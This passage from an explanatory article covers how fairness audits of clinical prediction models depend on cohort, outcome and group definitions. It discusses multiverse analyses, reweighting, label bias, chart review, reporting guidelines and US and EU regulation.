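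$$\max\Big(\max_{a,b}|\text{TPR}_a-\text{TPR}_b|,\ \max_{a,b}|\text{FPR}_a-\text{FPR}_b|\Big)$$

The fairness score is 0 when error rates are equal across groups and 1 at worst. Nine decisions about building the model, such as the type of model and the cutoff for a positive prediction, gave 61,440 combinations, or universes. Their fairness scores ranged from 0 to 1, although many of the models were about equally accurate.

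The researchers then held each model fixed and changed only how they evaluated it. They either compared White people with everyone else or kept all racial groups separate. They included or excluded small groups, and they used the full test data or one of six subsets, such as Los Angeles County or US citizens only. Combining these choices gave 28 evaluations of each model. For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest scores differed by at least 0.9. A model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 when evaluated on all groups and the full test data, and 0, a perfect score, under another evaluation.

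These results probably exaggerate how much an ordinary audit's findings would change under different definitions. The metric takes the largest gap between any two groups, and the smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the data. If a group has only one person with the outcome, its true positive rate is either 0 or 1, so the gap can be close to 1 for almost any model. Simson and colleagues also included options that they strongly discourage, such as dropping minority groups from the evaluation, because researchers do use them. The results would vary less in an analysis limited to defensible choices, with a minimum group size.

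The spread also depends on which definitions the auditor includes. If an auditor adds five versions of one rule that favours the model, most universes will look favourable, so the share of universes without a gap is not the probability that the model is fair. The method is more useful for finding which choices matter. It need not take much computing, since a random 1% of the 61,440 universes was enough to identify the same main decisions as the full set. Re-evaluating a finished model 28 times also takes little computing.

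### Sixty-four cohorts of COVID-19 patients

Haghighathoseini, Wojtusiak and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cohort Selection Criteria*, applied much the same idea to hospital records. They used the National COVID Cohort Collaborative, which pools data from more than 70 American health care institutions, to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data. Four decisions with two options each gave 16 cohorts:

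- whether a patient needs a positive laboratory test or can qualify by diagnosis code
- whether to find hospital stays by a text search or by the database's own variable
- whether the positive test can come up to seven or up to ten days before admission
- whether to drop stays without an exact admission time

Two more decisions, whether to drop records without a provider identifier and whether to drop those without a location, raised the number of cohorts to 64. The researchers trained three types of model on each cohort and tested each model on every cohort. They assigned each patient to either training or testing for every cohort, so no patient could be in the training data of one cohort and the test data of another.

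The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across the 64 cohorts for two of the model types.

| Model | White | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.68–0.75 | 0.69–0.78 | 0.71–0.81 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.57–0.86 | 0.61–0.90 | 0.50–0.97 |

The gradient boosting model's performance for Asian patients ranged from useless to almost perfect, depending on the cohort. Among the 16 cohorts, the rule about admission times had the most influence, perhaps partly because it removes whole hospitals if some of them never send exact times. Demographic parity and equal opportunity varied little between men and women but substantially by race, ethnicity and age. Calibration also changed with the cohort.

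We cannot tell from the ranges whether the gap between two groups ever changed sign, because the lowest values for White and Black patients may come from different cohorts. The study has no confidence intervals because resampling such a large dataset was not feasible, so some of the spread for Asian patients could be chance. Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. The highest AUROC for random forests on the full data was 0.84 among the original 16 cohorts but 0.78 among the 64, which should include those 16. The study is good evidence that routine data-cleaning rules can change subgroup results, but its exact ranges need checking.

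### Choosing the flattering definition

A researcher who chooses a definition after seeing the results can pick one that supports a preferred conclusion. Simson and colleagues call this "fairness hacking", after p-hacking, in which researchers vary an analysis until a result becomes statistically significant. From the nine Florida results, a developer could report the one-point racial gap found using code plus drug with high-continuity training data, while a critic could report the 25-point gap found using repeated codes with low-continuity training data. Both would be reporting a real result based on a published definition of diabetes.

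A team can choose definitions selectively without acting in bad faith. If it finds a large gap, it may look for mistakes in its outcome definition, change it, and stop looking when the gap shrinks. If nine definitions gave gaps that varied independently around a true gap of 10 points, with a standard deviation of five points, the lowest of the nine would average less than three points.

Fixing one definition before computing any error rates prevents this. It also forces the auditor to decide what the audit should measure. *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* treats inclusion and exclusion criteria as part of specifying the estimand, the quantity that a validation is meant to estimate. Audits that use different diabetes definitions then estimate different quantities, so averaging their results would not produce a better estimate. A clinic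 planning how many people will start treatment could reasonably use the code plus drug definition. A screening programme for undiagnosed diabetes would do better with blood results, ideally from people who were tested regardless of symptoms.

A definition fixed in advance can still be a bad one, and an auditor who knows the earlier literature may already know which definition tends to produce a small gap. Readers also can't tell from a single result how much it depends on the definition. If the Florida researchers had committed to repeated codes, they would have reported an 11-point gap against Black patients without showing that a drug requirement reverses it.

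The two approaches work well together. The auditor commits to one definition that fits the model's use, lists the defensible alternatives at the same time, and audits the finished model under all of them. If the gap keeps its sign and rough size, the choice of definition mattered little. If it changes sign, the auditor finds the patients whom the definitions classify differently and reads a sample of their charts. In Florida, those would include patients with repeated diabetes codes but no prescription or high A1c result on record, who may have mild diabetes, be treated elsewhere, or not have diabetes.

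## Checking and reporting the definitions

In Florida, the racial gap in false positive rates changed sign depending on how diabetes was defined. An auditor then has to find out whether the model or the definition is at fault. A gap can also appear when both are sound, because one group arrives at the hospital sicker than the other. The auditor can test for this difference in sickness with the records alone, but checking the labels usually requires people to read charts.

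### A perfect model can have unequal error rates

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, studied the best possible model, which gives every patient the true probability of the outcome given the inputs, $f^*(X) = P(Y=1 \mid X)$. They first worked out how this model performs when the groups differ, assuming correct labels and a representative cohort.

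In the simplest case, called covariate shift, one group has more patients with high-risk inputs, but patients with the same inputs have the same risk in both groups. Suppose the only input is whether a patient is mildly or severely ill on arrival. In both groups, 10% of mildly ill and 50% of severely ill patients die. The ideal model gives them scores of 10% and 50%, respectively, and the hospital flags everyone who scores 50%.

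| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill (deaths) | 800 (80) | 400 (40) |
| Severely ill, all flagged (deaths) | 200 (100) | 600 (300) |
| True positive rate | 100/180 = 56% | 300/340 = 88% |
| False positive rate | 100/820 = 12% | 300/660 = 45% |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 50% |

The true positive rates differ by 33 percentage points, although equally ill patients get the same score and no model with this input could predict better. To close the gap, the hospital would have to flag some mildly ill patients in Group 1 or leave some severely ill ones in Group 2 unflagged.

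Pfohl and colleagues repeated the analysis for other differences between groups. The table shows whether the ideal model is certain to satisfy two fairness criteria when group is not one of its inputs.

| How the groups differ | Sufficiency | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| One group has riskier inputs, but the same inputs mean the same risk (covariate shift) | Yes | No |
| The inputs are alike, but the same inputs mean different risks (outcome shift) | No | No |
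| The disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both (label shift) | No | Yes |
| The disease is equally common but looks different (presentation shift) | No | No |

With group as an input, the ideal model satisfies sufficiency in all four cases, but it is no longer guaranteed to satisfy equalized odds, even under label shift. Real groups usually differ in several of these ways at once, so some gap in error rates is normal even for an excellent model and does not prove unfairness on its own.

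Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that the argument applies where accurate prediction is what patients need. It does not explain why Group 2 arrives sicker. If its members arrive sicker because they cannot get a doctor's appointment, the health system is unfair even though the model is accurate.

### Reweighting to remove differences in case mix

An auditor can check whether differences in illness account for a gap by giving the whole population the same mix of patients as one group. Let $V$ be the variable to control for, such as severity, and $m_i$ the quantity being averaged, such as whether the model flagged patient $i$. The auditor computes

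$$T_a = \mathbb{E}[m \mid A=a] - \frac{\sum_i w_i\, m_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = P(A=a \mid V_i)$$

The first term is the group's own result, and the second is the result for everyone, weighted to resemble the group. For a true positive rate, both terms are averages over only the patients with the outcome.

In the example, 800 of the 1,200 mildly ill patients are in Group 1, so each mildly ill patient gets a weight of 2/3. Each severely ill patient gets a weight of 200/800, or 1/4. The 120 deaths among the mildly ill then count as 80 and the 400 among the severely ill as 100, which gives a true positive rate of 100/180, or 56%. This equals Group 1's own rate, so $T_1 = 0$. The same calculation for Group 2 gives 88% and $T_2 = 0$, so severity explains the whole gap between the groups.

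Now suppose the record misses a random 40% of Group 2's deaths, perhaps because those patients died in hospices. Group 2's positive predictive value falls to 30%, while Group 1's stays at 50%. The weighted value for the population is 35%, so $T_2$ is −5 points and severity no longer explains the whole difference. The remaining difference looks small only because Group 2 supplies three quarters of the severely ill patients, so it is being compared mostly with itself.

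A result other than zero can have more than one cause. The same −5 points would appear if severely ill patients in Group 2 really did die less often, or if staff rated the severity of their illness differently. A result of zero can also mislead. If the hospital flagged only the mildly ill by mistake, the true positive rates would be 44% and 12%, and reweighting by severity would still give zero for both groups. Pfohl and colleagues warn that the method cannot separate the effect of case mix from the effect of a poor model, and recommend using it alongside the ordinary comparison of groups.

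The choice of $V$ determines what the auditor tests. Controlling for the model's score tests sufficiency. If the model does not use group, controlling for its inputs tests whether group still predicts the outcome given those inputs.

The researchers confirmed these properties on simulated data, then used a Californian census survey rather than hospital records. The inputs explained much of the difference between racial groups when the researchers predicted who earned over $50,000, but generally did not when they predicted who had public health insurance.

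### When the cohort itself misleads

These checks rely on the cohort representing the patients of interest. In one simulation, Pfohl and colleagues kept 80% of people without the outcome, but only half of those with it in one group and a quarter in the other. A model trained on such a cohort, with group as an input, can match the cohort's recorded outcomes perfectly.

| | First group | Second group |
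|---|---|---|
| Score | 30% | 30% |
| Outcome rate in the cohort | 30% | 30% |
| Outcome rate among everyone | 41% | 58% |

An auditor who has only the cohort data would find that the model is well calibrated in both groups and that sufficiency holds, meaning that group does not predict the outcome at a given score. These checks would miss the problem, and a larger sample from the same cohort would not help. The auditor needs outside information about how people entered the cohort, such as a flow diagram with outcome rates by group.

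Tools meant to find the cause of a gap have a similar weakness. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) tested one on synthetic patients for whom the cause was known. The tool was meant to distinguish gaps caused by inputs that stood in for group, such as neighbourhood, from gaps caused by unreliable labels. It was right in all 144 controlled cases. When given the wrong list of stand-in inputs, it identified none of the 48 cases in which the model was the cause, and it gave no warning.

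Roy and colleagues point out three possible explanations when a check finds no disparity, and the printed report looks the same for all of them. There may be no disparity, the check may have covered the wrong features, or the group may have been too small to reveal one.

### Checking a model against its own faulty labels

Developers normally test a model on patients they kept out of the training data. This can detect a model that has memorised its training patients, but not a faulty definition, because the test patients were labelled with the same rule.

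The hypothetical readmission model that used patients' distance from the hospital had this problem. It learned the gaps in the record, so it looked calibrated when checked against the same record.

Researchers can study this problem directly in medical images, because an expert and a machine can label the same image. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025) used breast MRI scans from 1,506 patients, each with one tumour outline approved by expert radiologists and another drawn by software. The software's outlines were less accurate for younger women.

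The researchers trained a model on scans from 349 patients in each of three age groups. They evaluated it with the Dice score, which measures how much two outlines overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the difference in average score between the oldest and youngest groups.

| Outlines used for training | Outlines used for scoring | Age gap |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Expert | 0.040 |
| Expert | Software | 0.056 |
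| Software | Expert | 0.066 |

Scoring the same model against the software's outlines made the age gap look 40% larger, which Parikh and colleagues call the "biased ruler" effect. Training on the software's outlines widened the gap measured against the expert outlines by 66%. These percentages are imprecise because Dice scores varied widely between patients, so each gap has a margin of error of about 0.03.

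An auditor who has only machine-made labels would use them for both training and scoring. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) tested that combination in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*. Their clearest results come from photographs of faces, not medical images. They left the outlines of men's faces alone and shrank the outlines for a chosen share of the women. The table gives the gap between men and women in overlap, which is the area two outlines share as a percentage of the total area they cover together.

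| Share of women with shrunken outlines | Gap measured against the faulty outlines | Gap measured against the correct outlines |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.4 points | 5.5 points |
| 75% | 10.0 points | 17.0 points |

As the labels got worse, the measured gap shrank slightly while the true gap tripled. An auditor with only the faulty outlines would have reported an improvement. On the breast scans, the faulty labels exaggerated the gap instead, so an auditor cannot correct for biased labels by assuming that they always err in the same direction. On skin lesion images, the measured accuracy hardly changed as the researchers gave more of the darker-skinned patients loosely drawn outlines.

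The 2026 study also tried to find label errors without using any correct labels. The researchers trained models on part of the data, used them to predict labels for the rest, and counted the places where the models confidently disagreed with the existing labels. When no outlines were shrunk, the suspected error rate was about 3% for both men and women. When half of the women's outlines were shrunk, the rate was 15% for women and still about 3% for men.

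The signal weakened when every woman's outline was shrunken, because the model had learned the error and its predictions no longer differed from the shrunken outlines. On the skin images, the suspected error rate was 27% for darker skin and 14% for lighter skin before the researchers changed anything. The gap could reflect worse outlines or harder images. The approach might also work for diagnosis labels, but it would probably fail for a disease that doctors miss in nearly all members of a group.

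### Reading the charts

To get a label from outside the rule, auditors usually ask clinicians to read patients' charts, including the notes, and decide who had the outcome. A sound review has these steps:

1. Write down what counts as a case before anyone opens a chart.
2. Draw patients at random from every combination of group, recorded label and model flag. A plain random sample would contain few cases in small groups.
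3. Have two clinicians read each chart without seeing the score or the recorded label, and a third settle disagreements.
4. Weight each reviewed patient by the number of patients they represent.

The undertested Group 2 from the earlier invented audit is an example of what a review can recover. Its 1,000 patients included 200 true cases, but doctors had tested only half of those cases. The record contained 100 positive labels, and the model had flagged 80 of those patients. It had also flagged 160 patients with negative labels. Another 740 patients were neither flagged nor labelled positive.

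Suppose clinicians review 50 of the 160 flagged patients with negative labels and find 25 cases, then review 148 of the 740 unflagged patients with negative labels and find four. Scaled up, that is 80 and 20 cases that the labels missed. If the positive labels are correct, the positive predictive value rises from 33% to 160/240, or 67%, and the false positive rate falls from 17.8% to 10%. Both estimates match the true values after a review of 198 charts.

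The true positive rate is less certain because it depends on the four cases among unflagged patients, each of whom represents five. The estimate would be 84% with two such cases and 73% with eight. An auditor who can do more reviews should review mainly unflagged patients.

### Combining a few reviewed charts with many unreviewed ones

Labelling one discharge summary can take up to ten minutes and often needs several clinicians. Gao and Gronsbell therefore developed a method, called Infairness, that also uses patients whose charts nobody has reviewed. The hospital already has the model's score and some background data for all of them. Infairness works within each group as follows:

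1. Clinicians label a random sample of patients.
2. In this sample, fit a regression that predicts the label from the score, the flag and other data, such as age and insurance.
3. Use the regression to give every unreviewed patient a probability $\hat{m}_i$ of having the outcome.
4. Compute the metrics from these probabilities. For the true positive rate, this is

$$\widehat{\text{TPR}}_a = \frac{\sum_i \hat{Y}_i\,\hat{m}_i}{\sum_i \hat{m}_i}$$

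where the sums cover the unreviewed patients in group $a$.

Earlier methods that inferred labels for untested patients could bring the inferring model's errors into the audit. Infairness limits this risk because clinicians choose the charts to review at random and the regression includes the flag. Fitting the regression makes the average predicted probability match the average reviewed label among both flagged and unflagged patients. The estimate therefore approaches the true value as the number of reviewed charts grows, even if the regression has the wrong functional form.

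Beta calibration, an older method, depends on a specific statistical assumption. In a simulation that broke the assumption, it understated the gap in true positive rates, and its 95% intervals contained the true gap only about 70% of the time with 400 reviewed patients. With 1,000, they contained it less than 40% of the time, because they had narrowed around the wrong value.

Gao and Gronsbell tested Infairness on a model that detects depression from discharge summaries in MIMIC-III. Clinicians' labels were available for 872 patients, and another 28,766 had none. True and false positive rates did not differ significantly between White patients and all others. Infairness cut the variance of both estimated differences by at least 43.5% compared with using the 872 labeled patients alone. Labeling about 1,540 patients would give similar precision, but the confidence intervals are only about a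 quarter narrower than with 872. If each summary took ten minutes to read, labeling the additional 670 patients would take one clinician about 110 hours.

As discussed earlier, the depression audit merges all non-White patients, who make up 27% of the cohort, and excludes anyone with more than three admissions in a calendar year. The method also needs enough reviewed patients in every group. With 100 reviewed patients, about 40 of them in the smaller group, the intervals from this method and the others were too narrow.

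### What reviewers cannot see

Chart reviewers work from notes that the same hospital staff wrote. In the depression example, both the model and the clinicians reviewing the charts relied on discharge summaries. If doctors asked some patients about their mood less often, or did not write down the answer, both the model and the reviewers would miss the depression.

In the undertesting example, the reviewers found every missed case. If the notes instead described symptoms for only half of the untested cases in Group 2, the review would find 40 missed cases among flagged patients and 10 among the others, and the corrected positive predictive value would be 120/240, or 50%. The auditor would have removed about half of the error and might believe that none was left. Hiding patients' race from the reviewers would not help, because the notes would still lack the symptoms.

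Notes are probably thinnest for patients who had few visits or no interpreter. An auditor can compare the amount of text per patient between groups, and reviewers can label thin records "not enough information" instead of counting those patients as healthy. The only full solution is a measurement that does not depend on a doctor's suspicion, like the blood tests UK Biobank gave every participant. A hospital could do this on a small scale by testing a random sample of consenting patients.

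### What authors should report

Readers can judge an audit's definitions only if the paper includes them. Three sets of guidelines cover this. TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a 27-item checklist for papers that develop or evaluate a prediction model. STANDING Together (late 2024) has 29 recommendations for documenting and using health datasets. Reviewers use PROBAST+AI (2025) to judge the quality of a prediction study.

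| | TRIPOD+AI | STANDING Together |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Data source, eligibility criteria, and the flow of participants through the study | Who is in the dataset, which groups are missing, and why |
| Outcome | Definition, time horizon, reason for choosing it, and whether its assessment was consistent across sociodemographic groups | Known errors and biases in the data, including labels |
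| Groups | Known health inequalities, and performance for key groups with confidence intervals | How the dataset recorded and categorised attributes such as race |

Reviewers using PROBAST+AI assess the participants and data sources, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. For example, they check whether the researchers defined the outcome the same way for everyone and without using the model's inputs. A sepsis model that uses oximeter readings would probably fail the second check if its label also depends on those readings.

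Tsalidis and colleagues propose that medical AI software carry a label disclosing how hospitals collected race and ethnicity data and the limitations of those data. The label would help buyers tell whether patients reported their own race and ethnicity or clerks guessed.

These guidelines let readers notice a bad choice of definition, but they do not prevent one. A paper could follow TRIPOD+AI closely and still use next year's spending as its outcome, provided it stated this and gave a reason. The guidelines also do not require repeating an audit under several definitions, as in a multiverse analysis.

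Andaur Navarro and colleagues reviewed 152 studies of machine learning prediction models in 2022 and found that the median study met 39% of the items in the original TRIPOD checklist. Only 4% fully reported the flow of participants, which readers need in order to see whom the inclusion criteria removed. These studies predate TRIPOD+AI, but newer reviews, such as the one of palliative care models, suggest that reporting by group is still rare.

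### Rules in the United States

In the United States, the main federal disclosure requirement is about to end. Since January 2025, developers of certified EHR software have had to give users 31 facts, called "source attributes", about each predictive tool they supply. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists them. They include the intended use and population, the data behind the model, the inclusion and exclusion criteria for the training data, the model's performance, and measures of fairness.

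This requirement applied to tools that developers supplied as part of certified software, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), so a model that a hospital built for itself could fall outside it. Developers had to disclose facts about a model, but the model did not have to pass any test.

The HTI-5 rule, published on October 28, 2026 by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), removes the requirement. ONC, which runs the certification programme, had proposed cutting 34 of its 60 certification criteria. The final rule cuts 14 and revises seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). It still eliminates the source attributes, which ONC calls AI "model cards", according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*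 (Pennic, 2026). The rule also removes the requirement that developers manage the risks of these tools.

Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that ONC proposed removing model cards because nobody had demonstrated their clinical usefulness and because removing them fitted the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The first reason is hard to assess, because the requirement had been in force for only about a year.

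The change has not yet taken effect. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) sets a general effective date 60 days after publication, which is December 27, 2026, and delays a few parts until January 1, 2027. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* scheduled the decision-support change for the general effective date. Unless the final rule moved that change, developers must provide the source attributes until December 27. After that, a hospital that wants to know how a vendor defined its cohort, outcome or groups will have to request this information, preferably in the contract.

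Hospitals have had a separate duty under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in federally funded health care. A 2024 rule required them, from May 2025, to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. HTI-5 does not change this rule, because it amends a different part of the regulations. The rule is poorly suited to some of the problems described here. For example, the cost-based model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race as an input.

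### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is closer to regulating the definitions themselves. As Tsalidis and colleagues summarise it, Article 10 requires the data used to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems to be as representative, error-free and complete as possible. Developers must also examine their data for possible biases. A test set whose labels miss half the cases in one group would be hard to defend under such a rule, provided someone detected the missing cases.

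These duties do not yet apply. A 2026 amendment moved the deadline to December 2, 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and to August 2028 for other high-risk systems (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The later date is for AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate, which would normally include prediction software that counts as a medical device. Emergency triage systems are on the Act's own list of high-risk uses, so the earlier date applies to them.

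The data requirements for the standalone systems stayed the same. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), a legal commentary that considers the Act too demanding, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only gained time. Because of the delay, no provision of the Act will oblige a developer to show that its outcome labels are equally complete in every group until at least December 2027.
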